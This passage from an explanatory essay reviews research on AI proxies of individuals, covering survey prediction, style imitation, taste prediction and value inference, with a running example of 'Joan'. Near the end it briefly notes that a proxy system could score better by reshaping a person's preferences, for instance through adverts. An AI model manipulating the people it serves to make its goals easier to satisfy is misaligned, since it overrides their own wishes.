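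Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others also get higher predictions. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given their demographics predicts 3 for both, so it misses each by one point and doesn't distinguish them. A model given their full records predicts 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but puts them in the right order. Similarly, in one of the 19 studies, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

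A charity deciding whom to approach first may only need to rank people correctly. Joan's children need her actual answer, so accuracy matters more to them. Neither result is encouraging. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

### Five distortions

When Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors, they found that the models' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The answers from the model given a person's full record were also closer to those from the model given no information (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's own answers (0.252). They call this insufficient individuation.

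A proxy's guesses should vary somewhat less from person to person than people's actual answers do. If a record predicts people's answers with a correlation of 0.2, the guesses with the smallest expected squared error have only a fifth of the answers' standard deviation. This narrowing is a serious fault in a simulated population, because researchers want to know how widely opinions vary.

Park and colleagues ran a version of the individuation test on their own participants. When given demographics, their model agreed with a generic model more often than with the participant (75% of answers versus 61%). When given the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the participant more often (73% versus 64%).

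The second distortion is stereotyping. In Peng's data, the answers based on a person's full record differed from those based on demographics by only 0.132 of the scale, less than they differed from the person's own answers or the generic model's. In the interview study, the answers of the model given both the interview and survey answers matched the person's 3.6 points more often than they matched the demographic prediction. But the model still linked people's opinions too closely to their politics. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among participants, 0.38 in this model and 0.57 in the model given demographics. If Joan voted conservative, such a model would tend to shift its prediction of her view on the bypass towards the usual conservative one.

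Peng's group also found that the models were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. This may be partly because some people answer more consistently than others. In the interview study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups shrank from 7.9 points with demographics to 5.2 with the interview and survey answers. The gap in how consistently those groups answered when retested was also 5.2 points.

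The fourth distortion is ideological bias. In Peng's studies, the models' answers expressed more trust in other people than the participants' answers did, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They also expressed more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising. Park and colleagues found almost no lean towards liberal or conservative answers, but they didn't test for opinions about technology. A model could predict Joan's party politics correctly and still underestimate how much she would mind a council using an algorithm to choose the road's route.

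The last distortion, hyper-rationality, is the tendency to answer as a better-informed and more logical person would. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives examples from the reasoning tasks in Twin-2K-500. One task tests whether an irrelevant number influences people's estimates of how many countries there are in Africa. The model Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a game of repeated guessing, every model chose the strategy most likely to win, but only 30% of people did. Another task uses a vaccine scenario to test whether people consider harm from acting worse than harm from doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, compared with between 0.2% and 9.4% for the models whose rates the paper reports.

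Hyper-rationality varies from model to model. Most of the models reproduced between five and seven of the 16 effects in the human data, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. A model can also reproduce a human bias because its training data describes that bias. For example, people tend to keep whatever option someone has preselected for them. Peng and colleagues found a strong version of this bias in the models when they used a classic experiment, but it disappeared when they used a new one.

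Experts had trouble anticipating these errors. Peng's group asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both humans and models. The actual average effect fell within the 95% confidence interval of their predictions in all five experiments for humans, but in only two for the models. Joan's family may likewise be better at guessing what Joan would have done than how a model of her will go wrong.

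### Why the results differ

On the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly, whereas Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for a near miss. Their similar scores, 72.8% and 0.748, therefore measure different things. Random guessing scored 35% in Park's study and 0.629 in Peng's.

The correlations are even harder to compare, because Peng's group compared people on one question at a time, while Park's group generally compared questions or traits within one person at a time. With the second method, a model with little information about the individual can still reach a high correlation. Most people say they are fairly agreeable and not very neurotic, so a model that predicts an average profile for everyone will get the order of many people's traits roughly right. In the interview study, the model with demographics reached a correlation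 of 0.73 on the Big Five, although its average error was the same as that from predicting the average score for everyone. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation and found that the within-person one was consistently higher.

But the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built models of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They gave the models up to 766 facts and answers about each person and tested them on 183 other questions. They reached a correlation of 0.590 when comparing people on each question, as Peng's group had. In a separate comparison, models given the full record were 10.8 points more accurate than a model with no information about the person, while the corresponding gain in Peng's studies was 1.4 points.

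A better language model doesn't explain the difference either. Kinzinger and Hartmann used three small open models that each run on a single graphics processor. Peng and colleagues had tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation set to zero. Model quality has some effect, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.8 points higher than the untrained Qwen model on the same interviews and surveys. None of these studies ran Claude Opus 5.5 on Peng's questions, which would be the most direct test.

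Another possibility is that models do better on familiar questions, although familiarity did little to help them tell participants apart in Zhang and Ma's study. The General Social Survey has been running since the 1970s, so a model has probably learned from published results which opinions tend to go together. Peng's questions often involved new material. The reasoning tasks that Zhang and Ma used are among the best known in psychology, but the correlations between people's answers and the models' were mostly below 0.30, and the models did no better than chance on about half of the tasks. Familiarity may still help a model reproduce the average result of an experiment.

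The best-supported explanation is that some records contain much more evidence about the test questions than others. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict the new outcomes from the same records. Even when it could learn from 650 other people's answers to a question, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Either the records contained little information about who would share an article or apply for a job, or XGBoost couldn't find it. The language model had no one's answers to the new question, yet it matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people's answers.

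The models had an easier task with the German panel. Kinzinger and Hartmann split the questions at random, so a test question about someone's job or migration history often had related questions in the record, even though the researchers had removed near-duplicates. Only seven of the 183 test questions were about attitudes, values and personality. The correlation of 0.590 is therefore good evidence that a model can fill in missing facts about someone's life, but weaker evidence that it can predict their opinions.

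Kinzinger and Hartmann emphasise the quantity of data, because randomly chosen questions worked as well as those on which people's answers varied most. But a larger random selection is also more likely to include something relevant, and they didn't test relevance separately. Predictions from Twin-2K-500 were weak even though it had plenty of data per person. Zhang and Ma compared relevance and quantity more directly. When they predicted Big Five answers, using only the information most relevant to those traits worked nearly as well as using the full record.

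The interviews in Park's study were also relevant to the test questions, although other researchers had designed the interview script for a different purpose. The script covered family, race, work and contact with the police, which bear on many questions in the General Social Survey. For the same reason, Joan's archive could be strong on one subject and weak on another. Her letters about two earlier bypasses are good evidence of how she would respond to a third, whereas a complete set of personality tests might provide very little.

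How builders present the record matters less, but it can still affect accuracy. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared original questions and answers with a prose summary. With the full record, every model was more accurate when given the original wording, by up to 9.8 points. The summaries left out nuance. For example, one participant had chosen the lowest of six levels of agreement with a statement that she gets annoyed when others take her attention away, but her summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed. Summaries reduced accuracy much less in the interview study, perhaps because spoken answers contain fewer exact ratings to lose.

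### Unusual people

A model can do well on average by being right about ordinary people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models answer a 60-question Big Five questionnaire as each person. They compared the results with the people's real scores, then repeated the test without the posts.

The posts helped only sometimes. For openness, GPT-4's average error fell from 0.58 to 0.50 with the posts, but two smaller models had errors of 0.47 without any information about the person. Half of these users scored 4.25 or higher on openness, so a model that rates everyone as open will often be nearly right. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest scores and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. If Joan was much less open to new ideas than most people, a model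 like this could have a low average error and still be far off in its estimate for her.

Di Cursi and colleagues mainly compare the models with random draws from the population's scores, which is an easy standard to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, a random draw misses by about 1.4 times as much as always guessing the average. The users also had fewer than 900 words of posts on average, and the models were old or small. The results are weak evidence about what a current model could do with thirty years of email, but they show that a model can have a low average error without distinguishing much between people.

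The German panel gives a more hopeful result for unusual answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided their questions by how well a model did with no information about the person. Giving the model the full record instead of only demographics improved accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. Personal information therefore helped most where the model's guess without it was often wrong. But these were unusual answers to particular questions, and someone who is unusual in many ways at once could be harder to predict.

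### Similar scores from different patterns of answers

Psychologists measure a trait by adding up several answers, assuming that each reflects the same underlying quality. A model can give Joan the right openness score even if it gets some of her answers wrong. Zhang and Ma tested whether each question had the same relationship to its trait in the models' answers as in people's. This property is called metric invariance, and researchers need it to treat two sets of scores as measuring the same thing.

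No model fully passed. On one personality questionnaire, the relationship between a question and its trait differed significantly between the models and people for more than half of the questions, and was often stronger in the models. There were fewer such differences on a second questionnaire, but still some. This fits what Park and colleagues found on the General Social Survey, where the models' answers were more strongly correlated with one another than the participants' answers were. The average correlation between pairs of answers was 0.12 among participants, 0.21 in the model with interviews and surveys, and 0.36 in the model with demographics.

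Joan might have loved new ideas and been bored by art galleries, although questionnaires count both interests towards openness. A model that treats the two as closely connected could give her a moderate interest in each. It would then get her overall openness score right but mispredict how much she would enjoy a lecture or an exhibition.

Correcting the models' average answers doesn't solve this. Zhang and Ma used real answers from some participants to measure how far off the models were on each question, then adjusted the predictions for everyone else. This largely removed the difference in average trait scores but barely improved the models' ability to tell who would give a higher or lower answer to a particular question. The same correction could remove a general tendency in Joan's system to overrate people's interest in art, but the system would need evidence about Joan herself to show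 that she disliked galleries.

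## Reproducing a person's style and predicting their taste

Imitating Joan's style and predicting her taste are separate abilities. A system that overrates her interest in galleries might still write a letter that her daughter would take for hers. Suppose Joan wrote short, dry letters but loved long, ornate novels. A system that inferred her taste from her own prose would recommend the wrong books, and one that wrote like her favourite novelists would not sound like her. Style can also be separated from opinion, since removing a speaker's phrasing from an interview only slightly reduces a model's accuracy on survey questions.

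### How a model picks up a style

A language model imitates a style by shifting the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. A general model might give a high probability to "announced" after the words "The council has". Putting thirty of Joan's letters in the prompt makes "managed" more likely, and fine-tuning on the letters has a similar effect.

Rhythm changes in the same way, because punctuation marks are tokens too. If every word had a 1 in 20 chance of ending the sentence, sentences would average 20 words. Raising the chance to 1 in 12 would lower the average to 12. In a real model the chance depends on the grammar of the sentence so far, but examples of short sentences still raise it.

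Fine-tuning a model on a person's writing shifts its subject matter as well as its style. Joan wrote a great deal about drainage, so a model fine-tuned on her letters may bring up drainage in a note of condolence. The model also tends to revert to the even, helpful tone that developers train into chatbots.

### Testing the match

Forensic linguists have long used authorship tests to work out who wrote a disputed text. An attribution test picks the likeliest writer from a list of candidates, and a verification test decides whether two texts have the same writer. Many current programs turn each text into a list of several hundred numbers. They learn from thousands of writers to produce similar lists for texts by the same person. The usual measure of the difference between two lists, a and b, is the cosine distance:

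distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, calibrated such a program on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. Two reviews were 0.20 apart on average if the same person wrote both, compared with 0.37 if different people did. A cut-off of 0.26 best separated the two groups, so they counted an imitation as successful if it was closer than that to the author's real reviews. They then picked the 100 most consistent reviewers, each of whom had written reviews that all passed this test against one another. Each of six models was given three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new one about a different kind of product.

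Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT 5.2 never succeeded. On average, the reviews produced by every model except Gemini were no closer to the target author's than a different person's would be.

Gemini did well largely by copying. Across 200 reviews, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences it had just read, such as "happy with this purchase I would buy this again". Telling it not to copy reduced the number only to 690. Gupta and Ishihara found 58 exact matches when they compared each author's own reviews with one another. Most of the other models had the opposite fault and reused an author's pet phrases less than the author did. A good imitation of Joan would repeat some of her expressions without copying whole sentences from her old letters.

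Five of the six models imitated an author more closely when the author's reviews resembled one another. Whether the author's style was unusual made no reliable difference. If Joan wrote stiffly to the council and playfully to her sister, her builder could probably imitate her better by keeping the two sets of letters separate than by asking for an average of them.

These models date from late 2025 and worked from only simple instructions and a few pages. More elaborate methods have done better. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which attacks designed to defeat authorship tests succeeded up to 78% of the time. But a text that defeats such a test may not sound like Joan to people who knew her.

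### Ordinary writers and famous ones

The kind of writing matters as well. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 everyday authors. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another piece by that person, and had to write the full piece. A verification program then compared the result with the original. The table shows how often the program judged the two to be by the same author when GPT-4o did the writing.

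| Kind of writing | With five samples | With the summary only |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Emails | 96.2% | 85.0% |
| Forum posts | 63.7% | 56.7% |
| Blogs | 19.4% | 8.2% |

The high score for news is weak evidence that GPT-4o can imitate a journalist's style, because it scored almost as high without any samples of the journalist's writing. The summary gave it the subject, and authorship programs respond to subject as well as style. The samples helped more with emails and blogs, but four out of five imitation blog posts still failed.

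Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference, but choosing samples on the same subject as the new piece made the imitations worse. The share of imitated emails for which an attribution program ranked the true author in its top five fell from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow selection shows the model too little of the author's range. This is a problem for retrieval, which would answer a question about the bypass by fetching only Joan's letters about bypasses. The builder could add a few unrelated letters to every prompt to help the model capture her voice.

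Neither study included famous writers, who should be easier to imitate because a model has usually been trained on their books and on other people's parodies and descriptions of them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of well-known authors by trained writers and by language models. Expert readers preferred the human imitations when the models were only prompted, but preferred the models' imitations when the models had been fine-tuned on an author's complete works. So prompting can fail even for a famous author, and the amount of text available for fine-tuning may matter more than fame. Thirty years of email might be enough for Joan, but most people's children would have far less text to use.

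### Recognising someone's reply

A reply can match Joan's rhythm and still express a view she would have found ridiculous. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests manner and content together. A model reads someone's earlier messages, then a new message, and picks the person's actual reply from four options. The test has 5,687 items from Chinese microblogs, Telegram chats and dialogue from eight novels. Random guessing would score 25%.

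| Source of the replies | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5 Chat | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblogs | 34.9% | 46.9% | 53.9% |
| Telegram chats | 41.2% | 77.4% | 84.4% |
| Novels | 66.3% | 89.4% | 90.2% |

The microblog row is the most informative because its three wrong options were real replies by other users to similar posts. For the novels, and apparently for the Telegram chats, a language model wrote the wrong options, so a model could score well by picking out the one sentence a human had written. The novels are also old enough to be free online, so the models were probably trained on them.

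Writing a reply was harder for the models than recognising one. GPT-5, used as a judge, compared each model's own reply with the three wrong options and chose the one that best fitted the person. It chose the model's reply less than half the time, even for the best model. When it rated how closely the replies matched the real ones on a scale from 1 to 5, no model averaged more than 2.13. GPT-5 agreed with human raters nearly as well as they agreed with one another, so the low scores probably aren't due to unusually harsh judging.

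Du and colleagues also broke the results down by skill. The models were best at matching vocabulary and opinions, and worst at matching tone and recalling personal details. However, the paper's abstract lists sentence structure rather than tone as a weak point.

People found the task hard too. On 50 microblog items, the majority vote of three annotators was right 66% of the time and GPT-5 was right 60% of the time. The difference is three questions, though Du and colleagues take it as a sign that the models still fall short of people. The annotators worked from the same posts as the model, so Joan's sister, who had sixty years of practice, would be a much tougher comparison.

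### The Dennett experiment

The Dennett trial that Annoni and colleagues cite is the best-known test with a real, named person, though its model is now several generations old. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles, most of Daniel Dennett's philosophical writing. For each of ten questions, readers saw Dennett's short answer alongside four from the model and guessed which was his. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

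The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, but the researchers had expected 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48%. The 98 ordinary research participants, who had to say which answer came from a human philosopher, did little better than chance.

The experts picked Dennett's own answer 51% of the time, but this does not mean that the model passed for him the rest of the time. Their wrong guesses were spread over four machine answers per question, so a typical machine answer drew about 12% of the votes. On two of the ten questions, however, more experts chose a particular machine answer than chose Dennett's.

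One of those questions asked whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven experts chose a machine answer that said we probably already had. Five chose Dennett's, which said that today's smart machines have no beliefs and that the reliable way to make a robot with beliefs is to have a baby. The experts went wrong because they knew his work well. For most of his career, Dennett had held that a thing has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as if it did, and he had included chess computers. He grew more sceptical about AI late in life, but his sceptical writings made up a small part of his work.

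Schwitzgebel (2025) suggests in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that the machine's answer in this case was arguably truer to Dennett's body of work than Dennett's own, but it was still wrong about what Dennett thought. Of the four standards of faithfulness, the model met recognition here and failed prediction. Joan's family could make the same error if the system defended the opinions she held for forty years and the family had forgotten that she dropped them at 70.

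A builder could give recent writing more weight, as a reader of Schwitzgebel's post proposed. Schwitzgebel agreed, but warned that giving too much weight to a small body of text could make the model's answers strange or unstable. Dennett wrote enough that even his last years might suffice, but Joan's last two diaries might be too little text.

It is also easier to pass for Dennett in a single paragraph than in conversation. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser did not regard the trial as a Turing test, because readers couldn't ask follow-up questions, which tend to expose a plausible paragraph with no thought behind it. The trial also doesn't show how much of the likeness was style. Schwitzgebel's impression is that the model captured Dennett's content better than his wit.

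Following this experiment, Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's, built a replica of him called e-Schwitz. Sharma argued that such systems trade fidelity against novelty, because a perfectly faithful system could only quote the person, and one that departs too far from their writing loses what was distinctive about them. Karpus and Strasser have used Derek Parfit's work on personal identity to ask when a replica would count as an extension of the person. Neither project establishes how often a current model, fine-tuned on the same books, would fool the same experts.

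### Shared and private taste

Some of Joan's taste is predictable without knowing anything about her, because people share many tastes. Johannes Hönekopp (2006) measured how much people agree about faces by having them rate the attractiveness of the same photographs more than once, which let him separate each rater's lasting preferences from inconsistency. Shared and individual taste mattered about equally in their ratings.

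Earlier researchers had thought that taste in faces was almost entirely shared, because the average ratings of two groups usually agree closely. But averaging hides private taste. If the ratings of any two people correlate at only 0.3, the average ratings of two groups of 50 will correlate at 0.96:

(50 × 0.3) / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 0.96

Individual taste matters more in art. Vessel, Starr and Rubin (2012) asked 16 people how strongly each of 109 paintings moved them, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was only about 0.13. Vessel and colleagues (2018) found that people agreed much more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and artworks. A model's prior should therefore predict Joan's taste in landscapes fairly well and her taste in paintings poorly.

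### The factor model

Recommendation systems have a standard way to combine shared and private taste:

rating = average + person's leniency + item's appeal + (person's taste vector · item's feature vector)

The average is over everyone's ratings. Leniency is how far above or below that average this person tends to score things, and appeal is how far above or below it people tend to score this item. The last term represents this person's particular taste. Each vector is a short list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

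Say that readers rate novels out of 5 and that the average is 3.5. Joan is a slightly harsh marker, at −0.2, and a certain novel is popular, at +0.4. Her taste vector is (0.8, −0.5) and the novel's feature vector is (1.0, 0.6). Her predicted rating is

3.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 + (0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 4.2

Without the vectors, the prediction would have been 3.7, so her private taste adds half a point. For an equally popular novel with features (0, 1.0), her taste would subtract half a point, making the prediction 3.2.

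An algorithm starts with arbitrary vectors and adjusts them to reduce the squared errors on known ratings, with a penalty for large values. Nobody has to decide in advance what the numbers stand for. The first might end up high for novels about landscape and the second for satire, or they might capture something that no critic has a word for. The penalty works much like the shrinkage formula, keeping Joan's vector close to zero until she has rated enough books to justify moving it. Other readers' ratings determine the books' features, so the system can learn a lot about her taste from a few dozen of her ratings. For a book that no one has rated, the system has to estimate the features from something else, such as the text.

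### How accurate taste prediction is

The clearest comparison between predictions and people's own consistency comes from film ratings. In 2006 Netflix offered a prize for predicting its customers' ratings, on a scale of one to five stars. Predicting each film's average rating gave a typical error of about 1.05 stars. The winning entry in 2009 blended many models, including factor models, and reduced the error to 0.86. These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. In the same year Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver had 118 people rate 100 films three times. Their ratings differed between occasions by 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on the comparison.

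These figures imply that the winner closed between 40% and 80% of the gap between the film's average and retest agreement. This is only a rough guide, because the range is wide and the two groups of people were different. Still, it suggests that a system can close a good part of that gap without modelling why anyone likes a film.

For photographs, the benefit of personalizing a model depends heavily on how many ratings the person has supplied. *Personalized Image Aesthetics* (Ren et al., 2017) began with a model of general taste, whose predictions correlated at 0.51 with an individual's ratings. Adding ten ratings from that person raised the correlation only to 0.52, and adding a hundred raised it to 0.55. By 2020, Zhu and colleagues reached about 0.67 with a hundred ratings, using a better method of learning from few examples. A correlation of 0.67 would be close to the limit if people's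 repeat ratings of the same photographs correlated with their first ratings at 0.7, but mediocre if they correlated at 0.95.

Many commercial systems now learn mainly from what people click, play or buy. This gives them far more data, but about what people choose, which is slightly different from what they admire. Joan might have bought a thriller at every airport without admiring any of the books.

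### What a taste vector leaves out

The factor model predicts that Joan will give the novel 4.2 but does not represent her reasons. Perhaps she liked novels about landscape because she enjoyed catching authors' mistakes about terrain, and gave high marks to those who got it right. The model would predict the same rating for a new novel that had the same features but described a river running uphill, an error that would infuriate her. Her letters might reveal the reason, and a language model that had read them could lower the estimate, but only if it also had information about the river.

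Private associations are harder to predict. If a mediocre song was playing when Joan met her husband, she may have loved it for fifty years. Other people's ratings contain no trace of this, and her love of the song doesn't help predict how she would rate similar ones. The factor model treats her rating as noise, even though she would give the same rating every time. This is one reason a model can fall short of retest agreement even with plenty of data. A line in her diary could reveal the association, but if she never wrote it down, the system has no way to find out.

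Taste also changes with exposure, and not always in the same direction. James Cutting (2003) showed his students lesser-known Impressionist paintings in passing throughout a course, and by the end they no longer had the usual preference for the famous ones. Meskin, Phelan, Moore and Kieran (2013) tried something similar with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a popular painter whom critics despise, and their students came to like the paintings less. Familiarity seems to help good paintings more than bad ones, though two classroom experiments are weak evidence for a general rule.

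A builder can let Joan's vector change over time, as versions of the factor model did during the Netflix competition. This tracks changes that have already appeared in her ratings, but her children can't use it to learn whether she would have come to like a novel she abandoned at page 50 if she had read to page 300.

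## Inferring what a person values

Joan's smoking got in the way of other things she wanted, which the novels she enjoyed seldom did. Suppose her bank statements show that she bought a packet of cigarettes on 500 of 520 Fridays over ten years, while her diaries from the same period contain fourteen resolutions to give up. Her children could easily guess what she would have done on the next Friday. It is harder to say whether she valued smoking, and a proxy with access to her bank account would need that information.

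### Stated, chosen and endorsed values

Joan's stated values are whatever she says matters to her. Economists who study "revealed preference" look at her choices instead. If she bought cigarettes when she could have kept her money, they conclude that she preferred the cigarettes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people also have desires about their desires. Joan could buy cigarettes because she craves them but wish she didn't crave them, and then she has chosen something she doesn't want to value.

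What Joan valued, what she wanted to value, and what she would have come to value after thinking it through each require different evidence, and none of it is conclusive. When she told her doctor that she valued her health, she may just have been saying what people say to doctors. Her diary resolutions are better evidence of what she wanted to value, but she may have written them only on mornings when she had a cough. To infer what she would have come to value, we would also need to know how she reasoned.

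### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer assigns each outcome a number, called a reward, and a program learns which actions earn the most reward by trying them out. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the program observes someone's actions and looks for rewards that would explain them.

To do this, it has to assume something about how well people pursue their goals. A common assumption is that they are rational with some random error, so that better options are more likely but not certain. For a choice between buying and not buying, this gives

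probability of buying = e^v / (1 + e^v)

where v is how much more reward Joan gets from buying, measured against the size of her random errors. She bought on 500 Fridays and abstained on 20, so v is the logarithm of 500/20, or about 3.2. On this reading she liked smoking a good deal, and the 20 Fridays were slips. If those Fridays came just after her resolutions, the method has dismissed the most telling evidence in the record as noise.

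Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman showed in 2015 that a program can infer a person's goals and particular biases together. One bias they included is hyperbolic discounting, which gives rewards and harms less weight the further off they are, with the weight falling fastest over the first short delay. In a simple version, the weight is 1 / (1 + delay in weeks). Suppose a packet of cigarettes gives Joan pleasure worth 5 when she smokes it and harm worth 100 fifty weeks later. At the counter, the pleasure counts for 5 and the harm for 100/51, or about 2, so she buys it. When she considers a packet she would smoke in four weeks, the pleasure counts for 5/5, or 1, and the harm for 100/55, or about 1.8, so she resolves to quit.

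This version explains the resolutions as well as the purchases, and it implies that Joan cared twenty times as much about the harm as about the pleasure. The first version implied that she liked smoking. Both versions use the same 520 Fridays but differ in their assumptions about how she turned her goals into actions.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and any pair for which p(R) = π fits it perfectly. Every possible reward function belongs to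 at least one such pair, because a planner can ignore the reward function and do what Joan does.

Three extreme pairs fit any behaviour whatever. Applied to Joan, they describe three different smokers.

| What she wants | How she acts on it | On Friday |
|---|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does (1 for each action she takes, 0 for the rest) | Picks the action with the highest reward | Buys |
| Not to do what she does (−1 for each action she takes, 0 for the rest) | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Buys |
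| Nothing (0 for everything) | Follows fixed habits | Buys |

Scientists usually break this kind of tie by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. We can work out Joan's behaviour from any pair that fits her, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The habit pair needs that program plus an instruction to ignore the goal, and the other two extreme pairs need only a few more lines. So all three are about as simple as any pair that fits her can be.

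A sensible account of her is probably longer, because the program has to specify things her behaviour doesn't settle: how strong her craving was at the counter, how much it weakened her judgement, and where the line fell between wanting a cigarette and failing to resist one. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture, supported by examples. They note that Americans and Indians in one study explained the same acts in systematically different ways, which suggests that an assessment of someone's rationality also contains information about the person making it.

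Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Any account of Joan has a mirror image, in which both the goal and the way of pursuing it are reversed. If one account says she wanted to stay well and mostly succeeded, except on Fridays, its mirror image says she wanted to be ill and mostly failed, except on Fridays. Written as a program, the second account needs only two extra minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't rule it out. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the sensible account came out shortest, but the result holds for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

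Another ten years of bank statements wouldn't help either, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what Joan would do in every possible situation, and the rival pairs still predict the same behavior. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the paper, compares this to two versions of general relativity that make identical predictions. No experiment could distinguish them, but a physicist could safely use either one.

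A person model that only has to predict Joan's shopping can likewise leave open what she wanted. A proxy that acts for her can't, because one of the three smokers would want it to order cigarettes and another would be furious if it did. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a related result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. It implies that if any goal is possible, then whatever the proxy does, its shortfall for some goal is at least half the worst shortfall possible.

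Examining how a person reaches a decision might help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house. She might want his money and have judged from the cards that she would win. Or she might want to charm him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he held the one hand that beats hers. The steps that led her to call differ between the two cases, so someone who could inspect them might be able to tell which she wanted. They would still have to work out which steps were about the cards and which were about Bob, because the steps aren't labeled in her brain.

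### Where the missing assumptions come from

People routinely work out what others want without getting stuck on whether they want the opposite. Joan's children, for example, would dismiss the idea that she wanted emphysema. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. The practical response to the theorem is to give the machine the same assumptions, which can come from general human psychology, the reasons Joan gave, or asking her directly.

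A language model has already learned a good deal of general psychology. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them answer nine other questionnaires as each person would. The relationships between questionnaires in the models' answers closely resembled those in the human data. Such a model would assign a far higher probability to "smokes, wants to stop, can't" than to rival descriptions.

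The drawback is that the prior treats Joan as a typical case. If she was one of the few who weighed the risks and smoked contentedly, the prior makes the correct conclusion seem less likely. The prior can also be wrong about how well people plan. If the model overestimates how logically Joan reasoned, it could mistake 500 moments of weakness for considered decisions.

Her stated reasons are more specific. A diary entry that reads "must stop before the baby comes" gives a goal and a deadline. To use it, the builder has to trust Joan's account of herself, although the psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often reach moral verdicts by intuition and supply the reasons afterwards. The builder also has to decide that what Joan writes in her diary counts for more than what she buys at the newsagent's. Many people would agree, but that is a judgement about which of her wishes matter,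 and the builder can't derive it from the purchases or the diary.

Direct questions can cover situations the person never faced. If Joan had said she would take a free pill that removed the craving for good, that would be strong evidence that she smoked against her own wishes, but her children can no longer ask her. Questioning a living person takes time, and the answers can change with the order of the questions or after hearing an argument. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which of two ways of choosing was rational and then argued for one of them, and some participants changed their minds.

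Letting a system influence the person whose values it is learning is also risky. If a shop's software shows someone cigarette adverts and counts the resulting purchases as her preferences, the adverts have partly created the preferences it records. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system trying to satisfy a person's goals can score better by changing that person into someone easier to satisfy. A proxy for a living smoker that also recommended products to her could do this every week.

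### What models recover from interviews

In practice, builders don't use the theorem. They have a language model guess a person's values, then compare its guesses with questionnaires. A team from St Petersburg State University and two other Russian institutes did this in a study published in *IEEE Access*. Two press reports describe it: CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ* and Global Times' *SPbU scientists test how accurately AI can create psychological profile of person* (2026). The researchers interviewed 645 people, who then filled in questionnaires on 38 measures of personality, values, moral and social attitudes, and attachment to possessions. Five language models read each interview and predicted that person's answers.

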